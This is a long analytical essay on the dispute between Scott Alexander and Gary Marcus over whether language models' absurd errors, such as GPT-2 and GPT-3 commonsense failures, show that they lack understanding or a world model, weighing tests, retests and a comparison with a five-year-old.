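# Humanlike errors and machine understanding: the dispute between Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus

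## The dispute and its terms

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They write fluently but have made mistakes that strike adult readers as absurd. Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus disagree about what such mistakes show. Marcus takes them as evidence that the models do not understand what they write about. Alexander replies that children, dreamers and inattentive adults make similar mistakes, and that nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

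Alexander is a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He came to language models as an outsider. Like neuroscientists who favour the theory of predictive coding, he thinks the brain learns largely by guessing its next sensation and correcting the guess. He therefore saw a similarity between the brain and a machine that learns by guessing the next word.

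Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied under the psychologist Steven Pinker and later founded two companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust.AI. He often works with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who specialises in common-sense reasoning and co-wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with him. Marcus considers himself a nativist, meaning that he thinks minds start out with built-in machinery for representing things like objects, space, time and causes. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, started with almost no such machinery, so Marcus saw it as a test of the rival view, which he traces to John Locke, that experience is nearly all a mind needs. Both men came to the dispute with a theory of the human mind, so they have been arguing partly about people as well as machines.

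### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

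where the bar reads "given". Training runs the same calculation over text that people have already written. At each step the model pays a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. A tiny P means a large penalty. The training procedure then nudges the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to lower the average penalty. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, according to Marcus's essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient (2020).

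That penalty does not measure truth. The model can learn grammar and idiom from every sentence in the training text, but a particular fact may appear only a few times or not at all. When a fact is rare or missing, the model can still produce the right kind of word. Marcus found that GPT-2 correctly completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but for Mykonos it supplied "Creole", which is at least the name of a language. The random draw can also produce different answers to the same question. When Marcus asked three times which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks, he got Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

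A system trained this way may learn more than surface wording. For example, a network that kept track of where the characters in a story were standing would predict the next sentence better than one that did not, and so would receive a smaller penalty. Much of the dispute is about what the network builds internally to reduce the penalty, which the training rule does not specify.

Today's models also go through further training after next-token prediction. Kelsey Piper pointed out in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that a model trained only to predict the next token behaves very differently from the products people now use. Marcus's 2020 tests used raw models, which continue a text and have had no special training in answering questions.

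### The texts

The exchange is spread over seven years and several websites.

- 18 February 2019. Alexander compares GPT-2's rambling stories to dreams in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* on Slate Star Codex.
- February 2019. A machine learning researcher objects that GPT-2 is only a statistical pattern matcher. Alexander answers in a second post, which the SSC Podcast (2019) carried on 21 February.
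- January 2020. Marcus publishes his GPT-2 essay in The Gradient.
- 22 August 2020. Marcus and Davis publish *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, on GPT-2's much larger successor.
- 7 June 2022. Alexander puts Marcus's old questions to a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten and finds most of the failures gone.
- The next day. Marcus replies with *What does it mean when an AI fails?*
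- By 11 June 2022, when the SSC Podcast (2022) carried it. Alexander sets out his fullest case, including a test of a five-year-old, in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.
- Within days. Marcus answers with *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Alexander then breaks off the exchange.
- 2025. Alexander declares victory in a bet he had made with a reader in 2022, that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five intricate scenes. He had already claimed the win once, after three months. Marcus called the 2025 post a straw man, as Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's mentions of him, records.
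- 2025. Alexander turns the argument into satire in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* on Astral Codex Ten, a dialogue in which the devil Iblis cites human blunders to persuade God that people do not really understand anything.
- 26 February 2026. Alexander argues that people are predictors too, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten.
- 11 June 2026. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, lists what he thinks current models still lack.

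### Understanding, world models and pattern matching

Neither man defines understanding outright. Marcus comes closest in The Gradient, where he responds to the claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus thinks prediction is only part of comprehension. Shakespeare's audience understood him when he compared someone to a summer's day, though they had not predicted the comparison. A system can also predict that a number will follow "the total number is" without having worked out what happened in the story. For Marcus, comprehension is interpretation, which means inferring what has happened and keeping track of who did what to whom, where, when and why.

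Marcus doesn't specify how well a system has to do this. GPT-2 answered some of his questions correctly, and people also lose track of stories. He usually treats unreliable answers as a sign that a system lacks understanding. In places, though, he seems to include reliability in what he means by "understanding". In that sense, an unreliable system lacks understanding by definition, and its errors aren't evidence of any further deficiency.

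Alexander holds that understanding comes in degrees. In his second post of 2019, he illustrates this with a series of plagiarists. The laziest copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word. A more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one restructures the sentence. The most careful keeps only the concept and understands it well enough to put it in any words, and by then people no longer call it plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 was somewhere on this scale, behind most people. He does not say where on the scale understanding begins, so it is hard to say what would count against his view.

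The two also use "world model" differently. Marcus more often writes of "cognitive models of the world". In his second reply he describes a model that a system can build, question and reason about as the world changes, and keep in reliable long-term memory. He suspects that such models need explicit symbols, meaning stored propositions that a program can retrieve and compare, but he grants that he could be wrong about this remedy. He is less clear about how to recognise a world model that a network had learned for itself in an unfamiliar format. GPT-2 had no built-in account of objects or time, but its design does not show whether it had learned a partial one from its training text.

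Alexander's use of the term "world model" has shifted. In 2019 he wrote that modelling language necessarily involves modelling the world, which would give GPT-2 a rudimentary world model simply because it predicted text fairly well. In June 2022 he claimed less, even for people. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that humans have world models only in the sense that they have utility functions (the consistent rankings of outcomes that economists ascribe to ideal choosers). In both cases, he meant messy habits of thought that come close to the ideal when they are working well. By 2026 he used the term for whatever form the brain takes on in learning to predict its sensations. His example is a person facing a tiger, who can better predict what comes next by knowing that tigers pounce. Under this last definition, it is hard to see how any competent predictor could lack a world model. That may be true,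 but it makes the claim that language models have them much less informative than it sounds.

The term "pattern matching" causes the most confusion, because Marcus treats it as the opposite of comprehension, while Alexander thinks comprehension is made of it. Marcus likens GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by spotting keywords (if the user typed "wife", it asked about relationships), and says that GPT-2 merely has a larger database. Alexander thinks the brain starts with simple patterns, such as the edges of shapes, and builds more and more abstract ones on top of them, until some of the upper layers look like formal logic. He uses the term even for AI's successes, and wrote in 2025 that whenever people had said a task required real understanding, AI had gone on to do it "with better pattern-matching". Marcus never says how abstract a pattern may get before matching it amounts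 to having a model, although a pattern in text such as "things stay where people leave them" is also a fact about the world.

Alexander and Marcus have a real disagreement only if their terms don't assume either man's conclusion. Here, a world model is an internal representation of things, their relations and their causes that a system can use to answer new questions. Pattern matching means producing an answer based on its similarity to past examples, without representing the situation the answer is about. A network trained on prediction might use a world model, pattern matching, or each for different questions.

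### Three questions in one argument

Even with the terms defined, the exchange conflates three questions. Does an error show that the system lacks understanding now? Will larger models stop making the error? Is a system fit for use if it makes the error?

Much of the June 2022 exchange is about the scaling hypothesis, the claim that networks like GPT-3 gain general abilities mainly by being made larger and trained on more data. Alexander's case for taking it seriously was a rough comparison of sizes. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. For the human brain he offered 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible because nobody knows how to do the conversion. If it is anywhere near right, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how anyone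 would conclude from this that a brain-sized network must fail, but he did not claim that it would succeed. He put the odds that world modelling emerges from scale in the way he described at close to 50–50.

Marcus considered the same record an expensive experiment with a disappointing result. He objected in his second reply that he had never claimed proof, only evidence that researchers should consider other approaches. He pointed to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with 442 authors, on which some abilities improved as models grew and others did not. Alexander then gave a 40 percent chance that the first artificial general intelligence would need no further paradigm shift beyond such basics as sensors and a longer memory for text, and Marcus gave 10 percent. Alexander thought it 66 percent likely that nobody would have to add symbolic machinery of the kind Marcus favours, and Marcus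 thought it 20 percent likely.

These engineering forecasts could turn out right or wrong without settling what GPT-3 understood in 2022. Alexander makes a similar point in *My Bet*, where he imagines an ELIZA 2.0 that no longer greets the user afresh in the middle of a conversation. That would fix the specific complaint, but a critic could still fairly say that the program had no real intelligence. By the same reasoning, when Alexander reruns Marcus's questions on a newer model, a right answer is not evidence that the older model understood the question, and it may not be conclusive about the newer one. In his first reply, Marcus concedes that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but he sees no sign that the underlying problem has gone. He offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he too expected them to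 find plenty of errors, though he and Marcus disagreed about what those errors would mean.

The question of fitness for use comes mostly from Marcus's side. He and Davis warned in 2020 that readers could never really trust what GPT-3 produced, and Marcus later compared the unreliability of such systems to a crumbling house on a rotten foundation. He blames the unreliability on the lack of a world model, and so treats the practical fault and the mental one as the same. But understanding and fitness for use can occur separately. A surgeon at the end of a double shift understands surgery but should not operate. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, was superb at chess, and Alexander mentions it as a case of great power without general intelligence. In *My AI Opinions* he makes a similar distinction about current models, which he says are in a sense already smart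 enough for most knowledge work but are also confused and prone to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Someone deciding whether to let a model answer medical questions needs to know how often it makes errors and how much harm each would do, and can find out both without a theory of understanding.

Alexander's comparison with children and dreamers bears on what an error reveals about the mind or machine that makes it, at the time of the error. The comparison does little to help predict how GPT-4 will perform, or to show that a model can be trusted to give medical advice.

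## Marcus's inference from errors to a missing world model

One of the prompts Marcus gave GPT-2 is about someone who left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and hasn't picked them up. Asked where the clothes are, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". To know where the dry cleaning is, wrote Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, you need an internal model of the world and a way of updating it, and GPT-2 "simply doesn't have that". Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

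1. A system with a world model would not make this error.
2. GPT-2 makes this error.
3. So GPT-2 has no world model.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Alexander attributed roughly this argument to Marcus in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He originally wrote that Marcus took GPT's failures to "prove" his case, but changed the word after Marcus called that a straw man, since he had offered only "evidence (not proof)". Alexander explained in *Open Thread 228* that by "prove" he had meant giving evidence so strong that someone asserts the conclusion without caveats.

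Both men have a point. Marcus hedges in his disclaimer, which is about research strategy, but he hedges much less about what the models contain. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 learns correlations between words, "and nothing more".

The weaker argument, which Marcus says is his, would go like this:

1. A system without a world model is more likely to make this error than a system with one.
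2. GPT-2 makes this error.
3. So we should be less confident that GPT-2 has a world model.

How much an error should lower our confidence that a system understands depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the error if the system understands divided by the probability of the error if it does not. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call reasoning of this kind the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers. The suspicion is reasonable only if there is no equally good explanation of the failures on which the student can still do arithmetic.

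Marcus also had an explanation for the particular errors he found. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. The answer was wrong but of the right kind, a number, just as its wrong answer about the dry cleaning was a place. One would expect such errors from a program that has learned which kinds of words come next but isn't keeping track of the scene.

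### Five of the items

In Marcus's simplest prompt, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus recounts in The Gradient that Facebook's chief AI scientist dismissed such answers as a quirk of numbers, on which nobody had specifically trained the network. Marcus therefore also tested objects and places. In one prompt, the speaker leaves some keys at a booth in the back of a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". When Alexander ran both prompts on the 2022 version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten, it gave the correct total of three trophies but placed the keys "in my purse".

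Alexander partly defended GPT-3's answer about the purse. The prompt ends with "My keys are now", and people usually say "now" when something has moved. When he tried a version about someone who leaves keys on a table in a bar, GPT-3 continued that they would be gone by morning. When he asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

In the grape juice item, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because similar words often follow sentences like these in its training text, whereas an intelligent agent would have considered whether the mixture was safe. The story does hint at poison, since a storyteller has little other reason to mention the cold.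 But the full record of the tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), also includes the same story with three other additives. Davis and Marcus ran all four again on the newer version in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| Added to the cranberry juice | GPT-3 in 2020, most probable answer | GPT-3 in 2022, random draw |
|---|---|---|
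| Bleach | You are in hospital | You taste it, spit it out and pour the rest away |
| Suntan lotion | You are in hospital | No effect, unless you are allergic |
| Lubricant | You are in hospital | You gag and spit it out |
| Grape juice | You are dead | It won't taste great but will probably be fine |

Marcus and Davis marked the first three 2020 answers as successes. But a program that ended every such story in disaster would also have got three out of four right, and grape juice, the only harmless additive, led to the worst outcome. This comparison makes the three successes look less impressive, and it supports Marcus better than the grape juice answer alone. The 2022 answers do vary with the additive, though the one about suntan lotion is wrong.

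The fourth item is about a defence lawyer whose suit trousers are badly stained but whose bathing suit is clean, stylish and French. The prompt ends as the lawyer decides what to wear. In GPT-3's 2020 continuation, the lawyer chooses the bathing suit and a bailiff shows the lawyer into the courtroom. In the 2022 continuation, the lawyer chooses the bathing suit again, but the text adds that this would not normally be appropriate and suggests some excuses. Alexander gave that half credit, because the prompt obviously led towards the bathing suit and the answer acknowledged that it was a bad idea. Davis and Marcus got nearly the same answer, with the further suggestion that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather, but they marked it a failure, so the two sides disagreed partly about marking.

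Davis found the last item after other researchers reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's results on some tests. He asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's reasoning was that someone must bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

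### Would a world model prevent such errors?

A world model would rule these errors out only if it were complete, if the system consulted it every time, and if the system's answer matched the result. Marcus doesn't believe that people's world models are complete. In *The Next Decade in AI* he writes that cognitive scientists universally recognise that cognitive models may be incomplete or inaccurate, and that even imperfect ones are a powerful guide. A system with an imperfect model will go wrong wherever the model has a gap, so the first premise, taken literally, is false by his own account.

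A system may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Asking *when* a dead cow will be alive again presupposes that it will be. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) tried many wordings of the question, and when he asked whether a cow called Bess would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 correctly said no. GPT-3 seems to have learned, at least in some form, that dead cows stay dead, and the word "when" seems to have caused its error.

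This defence doesn't cover all of Davis's examples. He also asked when Bess would be alive again "in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk", and GPT-3 eventually answered Judgment Day. He then told GPT-3 that Bess had died yesterday after five years of giving 7 gallons of milk a day, and asked how much she would give in the next week. GPT-3 offered a logical solution, that a dead cow gives no milk, and a mathematical one, that 7 gallons a day for 7 days is 49 gallons, but did not choose between them. Whatever GPT-3 had stored about Bess, it failed to use her death to rule out the 49 gallons. Marcus wants AI systems to have a world model largely so that they can rule things out in this way. Davis does say that he cherry-picked these examples somewhat for failure, though not drastically.

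Finally, a model can have an ability and still give a wrong answer for an unrelated reason. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a mind is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the mistake of assuming that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability "auxiliary oversight". For example, a model that knows the grammar may still fail when asked explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, because it must also be able to produce such judgements. Grzankowski and colleagues point to the trouble models have had counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters.

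In one of Marcus and Davis's own prompts, a court draws sixty potential jurors and releases 38. They accidentally left a space at the end of the prompt, and GPT-3 produced a jury of twelve with forty-two people remaining. Without the space, it gave the correct answer, 22. They blamed the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens. Someone who saw only the first answer could have concluded that GPT-3 was unable to do the subtraction.

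The premise still holds in a weaker form. A system with a reasonably good world model should seldom make such elementary mistakes when the question is clear and nothing interferes. That may be all Marcus needs. But a few striking failures, however silly, cannot establish how often a system makes such mistakes.

### Trenton

The second premise can fail too, because an answer that looks like an error may not be one. Marcus counted it as a mistake when GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish"; Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. The GPT-3 of 2022 also wrote "Spanish", and continued as a speaker with eight years in law enforcement who was proud to be a Latina and a New Jerseyan.

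Alexander thought "Spanish" was a good guess. Nobody had told GPT-3 that this was a reasoning problem, and Americans don't inform one another, in English, that they are fluent in English. To predict the next word, a program has to combine two things: how many people from Trenton are fluent in a language, and how likely a fluent speaker is to write this sentence about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent are fluent in English and 15 percent in Spanish, but that one English speaker in 10,000 would write the sentence and one Spanish speaker in 100. Then the relative weights are:

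English: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095

Spanish: 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015

On these numbers "Spanish" is about sixteen times as likely, even though the program has the facts about Trenton right. Alexander then removed the second consideration by rewording the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", and GPT-3 completed it with "English".

Not everyone reads the original prompt as Marcus does. When the data-labelling company Surge AI gave it to its workers, 67 percent completed it with "English" and 33 percent with something else. One claimed to speak "Trentonish". Presumably they all knew that people in New Jersey speak English, and some were joking.

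The same defence works for another of Marcus's items, in which GPT-2 described someone from Hamburg as fluent in English, because a German writing in English has good reason to mention being fluent in it. The defence does not explain why GPT-2 described a person from Mykonos as speaking Creole.

Still, a sensible answer can have a shallow cause. GPT-2 also gave "Spanish" for Cleveland, and a program that ignored the town and completed "I speak fluent" with a common phrase might well do the same. Alexander took the proud Latina as a sign that GPT-3 had reasoned as he did, but a language model writes from left to right, so GPT-3 had already written "Spanish" by then. The reworded prompt is better evidence, since the answer changed when the question did. But "English" is a safe guess for any American town, and trying the same sentence with Hamburg and Mykonos would have been more informative.

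Marcus and Davis had expected people to reword their prompts. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they showed that GPT-3 classed the mixture of cranberry and grape juice as safe when they asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe". They objected that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. This is a serious objection to relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one to the claim that the knowledge is somewhere in the network, since Gwern (2020), in *GPT-3*, was surely right that a badly written prompt can hide it. A single right answer out of two options doesn't establish that claim either, because guessing would be right half the time.

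### How good the evidence was

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis direct access to GPT-3 in 2020, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. He ran 157 tests using about 80 distinct prompts, most of them at two settings. One setting always returned the continuation the model rated most probable, and the other drew at random. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded, without keeping a record, those it answered well. They marked 71 of the 157 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but they called these totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress.

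The article in MIT Technology Review printed six failures and linked to the full list. For two of the six, the other setting had produced an acceptable answer. In the printed example about getting a wide table through a doorway, for instance, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half, but in the random draw it proposed taking the table apart. Marcus later conceded that with so few trials of a program that answers partly at random, he and Davis could at best reach "a pretty good hunch".

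Alexander's retest had a different flaw. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, it used only prompts that an older model had failed, so it could detect improvement but not deterioration. Alexander ran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the first GPT-3 had failed, and he marked the answers himself. By his count, the new version got between five and seven of the nine right and scored 4.5 out of six on the others.

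Retesting only the questions a model failed can make it look better even if it hasn't improved. A model that gets each of 80 questions right half the time, by luck, would fail about 40 on a first run. If someone reran only those 40 on the unchanged model, about 20 would come out right, which looks like a rise from nothing to 50 percent. The 40 it got right the first time would show an equal fall if anyone reran them. Five of the six printed GPT-3 failures were generated with randomness turned off, so rerunning the same model would have given the same text. But a change to the network can alter which borderline answers come out right in much the same way.

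Davis and Marcus therefore ran 80 of their examples on the 2022 version, including those GPT-3 had got right. They scored 40 answers as successes, or 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020. Some answers got worse. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on the log in 2020 but counted only five in 2022. They noted that machine learning systems tend to improve on average, but that nobody ensures a new version keeps every right answer of the old one.

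This corrects Alexander's impression of rapid progress, though it doesn't show that there was little progress. With so few tests, chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 points in either direction. The two runs also differed in their settings. Davis and Marcus found the new version much less likely to give "risibly bizarre" answers, but most of this improvement didn't show up in the scores because they marked strictly. The improvement matters if the argument starts from mistakes too ridiculous for anything with a world model to make.

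### Strings and phenomena

Marcus's main reply to the retest was that what matters is whether the same general kinds of failure recur, rather than whether particular strings of words still produce them. He meant failures in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, and in keeping track of people and things. He had a good reason for this, because a system that lacks a world model should have trouble wherever it needs one, and a corrected answer to one published question may have another cause. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so Marcus could not tell whether someone had added his examples to it.

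*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raised the same worry. It includes a question about a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once responded by rambling about corn, krill and North Korean cell phones, but it now gave the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had tried to guard against cheating by checking each prompt with a similar one of his own. He found no sign of it, but he didn't list those prompts.

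Appealing to the general phenomenon can make Marcus's diagnosis unfalsifiable, if each new failure counts as confirming it and each success as fixing only one prompt. His proposed bet on GPT-4 has this weakness, because he and Davis could probably find failures within a day in any system that makes mistakes.

An older experiment that Marcus retells in *The Next Decade in AI* is a better guide to what a test should look like. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but it turned 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010. It is obvious to a person that the rule is to copy the whole number. The network made its errors on odd numbers, which it had not seen in training, and Marcus could trace them to the last digit always having been 0. One wrong answer would have shown little, but the pattern of right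 and wrong answers is strong evidence that the network had not learned to copy.

A similar test for language models might use hundreds of new stories in which somebody puts an object down and then goes somewhere else, taking it along in half of them. The names, places and objects would also vary. The testers would set the marking rules beforehand and give every story to both the old model and the new one several times. A model that keeps track of objects should answer according to whether the person took the object, while a model that relies on likeness to familiar text should be swayed by irrelevant details, such as whether the story mentions a pub or a library. The four cranberry juice stories are a very small test of this kind, and GPT-3 did badly on it in 2020 and rather better in 2022.

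Marcus had begun testing more systematically in December 2019, with a pilot benchmark on which GPT-2 scored about 20.6 percent. He also promised to post a YouTube video admitting he had been wrong about scaling if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could take in whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh.

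## Alexander's argument that people who understand make the same errors

Alexander answers Marcus with the parity argument, disputing the premise that a system with a world model would not make such mistakes. If people who clearly understand the world make them too, the premise is false, and the mistakes can't show that GPT-3 lacks a world model unless they also show that those people lack one.

Alexander's argument began in February 2019 as a comparison with dreams. GPT-2 had written a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings* in which Gimli was in the thick of the fighting but took no part in it, and Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that dreams are like this. When a machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 merely blends up the internet and returns a slurry of it, Alexander was tempted to reply that the researcher's mother did the same. He resisted, but wrote that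 he thought it would have been true. In his view everyone blends experience, and people blend it more finely than GPT-2 does.

Alexander expected critics to say that people also have some deep understanding that a pattern recogniser lacks. In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, Alexander (2019) replied that what we call deep understanding is a collection of faculties. GPT-2 had already picked up a few small ones that nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five. He denied making great claims for the program, and put people and machines on a level mostly by thinking less of people: "I'm trying to play down humans."

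### The five-year-old

In June 2022 Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl he knew. She scored 73 percent, and GPT-3 scored 63 percent. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that five-year-olds are worse than adults at practical reasoning, but "it's not like they're missing a brain lobe". He thinks they use the same mental processes as adults, but less well. He asked whether this child had the ability to model the world.

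The question is a dilemma for Marcus:

1. Suppose she has a world model. Then a mind can have one and still miss about a quarter of these questions, so missing some of them does not show that GPT-3 has none.
2. Suppose she has no world model. Then a mind can lack one at five and have one at twenty-five without anyone installing a new part. GPT-3's errors might show that it has no world model, but they would not show that its successors need anything more than growth and experience.

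The first answer does more damage to Marcus's case because it directly contradicts his premise. The second depends on Alexander's assumption that growing up adds no new machinery, which a nativist has no reason to accept. A child's prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is heavily involved in planning and reasoning, is still developing at age five. The second answer also concerns future models rather than what GPT-3 understood in 2022.

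Most people would probably say that the girl has part of a world model. That doesn't make Marcus's premise sound, because if someone with a partial model can score 73 percent, a system that scores 63 percent might have one too. But a system with no world model could also score 63 percent if enough of the questions resembled familiar text. The parity argument therefore removes a reason to think that GPT-3 doesn't understand, without giving any reason to think that it does. Alexander seems to accept this, since in a passage from *My Bet* preserved on Scene Wiki, he allows that Marcus is "possibly" right that people have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack.

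The test is a very weak measurement. Alexander tested one child and marked the answers himself. The percentages fit 11 and 9.5 marks out of fifteen, the number of prompts in his retest of GPT-3, so the child probably won by one and a half marks. With so few questions, her true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent. An earlier GPT model had failed those fifteen prompts, which if anything favoured the child, because questions that are hard for one language model are likely to be hard for the next.

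A five-year-old may also miss some of these questions simply because she does not know what lawyers wear in court or has never heard of Trenton. Such errors would not help explain how someone with a world model could lose count of three trophies, and the two totals do not show which questions she missed.

None of this matters much if Alexander wants only a counterexample. The strict version of Marcus's premise is that a system with a world model would *never* make these errors, and one child who understands trophies and still miscounts them is enough to refute it. But Marcus says he relies on the weaker version, that such a system is less likely to make them. To answer that, Alexander needs to know how often people who understand make these errors, which he can't learn from one child.

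### Other people, and the question of brain damage

For further comparison, Alexander mentions dreamers, adults who aren't concentrating (the subject of an essay by Sarah Constantin), Uzbek peasants whom the psychologist Alexander Luria questioned in the Soviet Union, and the Linda problem, a probability puzzle that many educated people get wrong.

He also quotes at length from an anonymous post on the forum 4chan. Its writer claims to have done psychological research on prisoners and found that most people with an IQ below 90 can't say how they would have felt yesterday if they had skipped breakfast and lunch, and instead insist that they did eat. Alexander concedes that he has no proof the writer is who they say they are, and his argument would be stronger without this unverified story.

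Alexander did think the post matched some of his own experience of giving cognitive exams to patients "from low-functioning populations". He doesn't say that these patients had brain injuries, and his remark about the missing lobe suggests that he wants examples of people who fail even though their brains have all the usual parts.

Alexander later considered a comparison with brain damage. His 2026 draft of Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* offered two explanations of why AI systems state falsehoods. One involved what he called Wernicke's, apparently the memory disorder in which patients fill gaps in their memory with invented events that they sincerely believe. He cut this explanation before publication. In the blog's comments he called it "a red herring", because he had no good sense of how an AI's training would encourage errors of that kind. The comparison is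 not part of his case against Marcus.

### World models as an ideal

Alexander's comparison of world models with utility functions is also a theory of why people make these errors. A utility function gives every outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, and an ideal chooser picks the action *a* with the highest expected total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes the action might have. Someone who chose this way could never prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Real people do sometimes have preferences that run in a circle. Economists use utility functions anyway, because people's choices often come close to what the formula recommends, but few would expect to find a table of utilities written in somebody's brain.

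Alexander thinks the same is true of world models. The five-year-old uses the same messy habits of thought whether she gets the location of someone's keys right or wrong. She gets it right when those habits come close to what a perfect model of the situation would give. On his view, asking whether she has a world model is like asking whether she has a utility function, and the only useful answer is how closely and how often she approximates one.

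Alexander suspects that Marcus thinks of world modelling as the job of a special part of the brain that works only some of the time. Alexander thinks it is one of the deepest layers of pattern matching, which the brain reaches as more brainpower becomes available, and that people use it to imitate formal logic, "very lossily". He compares his brain to a supercomputer that has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers. He felt "a sort of kinship" with GPT models because they also run on supercomputers and were slowly learning to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers as they grew.

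Alexander gives two biological arguments for this. The first is that when one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work. People also have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, though writing is too recent for evolution to have supplied one. He infers that brain tissue starts out fairly uniform and that training determines what each part does. The second is that people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only about five million years ago, which he thinks is long enough for evolution to enlarge a brain but too short for it to produce a fundamentally new kind.

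Neither argument rules out that brains start with structure that language models lack. Brain tissue that can take on many jobs may still have a good deal of structure built into all of it. Likewise, if human intelligence is a scaled-up chimpanzee's, the scaling started from an animal that had hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it and could already keep track of objects, places and other chimpanzees. The comparison shows that growth can do a lot for a brain that already has those abilities, but not how much it can do for a network that starts with almost none.

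A comment under the 2025 story on Astral Codex Ten offers newer evidence for the same theory. AI models learned to reason in steps after developers gave them a scratchpad and rewarded good chains of thought. The commenter thinks this makes deliberate reasoning look like ordinary intuition used slightly differently, rather than a separate faculty. This argument is better than the one from chimpanzees because it is about the kind of machine in dispute. But the evidence comes from models with this further training, and GPT-3 in 2022 did not work that way by default.

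The analogy with utility functions also proves less than Alexander wants. If having a world model means only that one's answers are usually close to those of a perfect model, then every wrong answer counts a little against having one, for people and machines alike, and the only thing left to find out is the score. If a world model is an internal representation of things and their causes, as Marcus intends, a person can have a bad one, just as a driver can have a bad map. Drivers with bad maps and drivers with no map both take wrong turns, and the useful question is how much more often those with no map do so.

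### How much one error should count

The answer to that question is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the error if the system understands divided by its probability if the system doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that the error is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the error counts against understanding. Multiplying the odds that the system understands by the ratio gives the odds after the error. If the odds were even before the error and the ratio is 0.5, they are one to two afterwards, a probability of one third.

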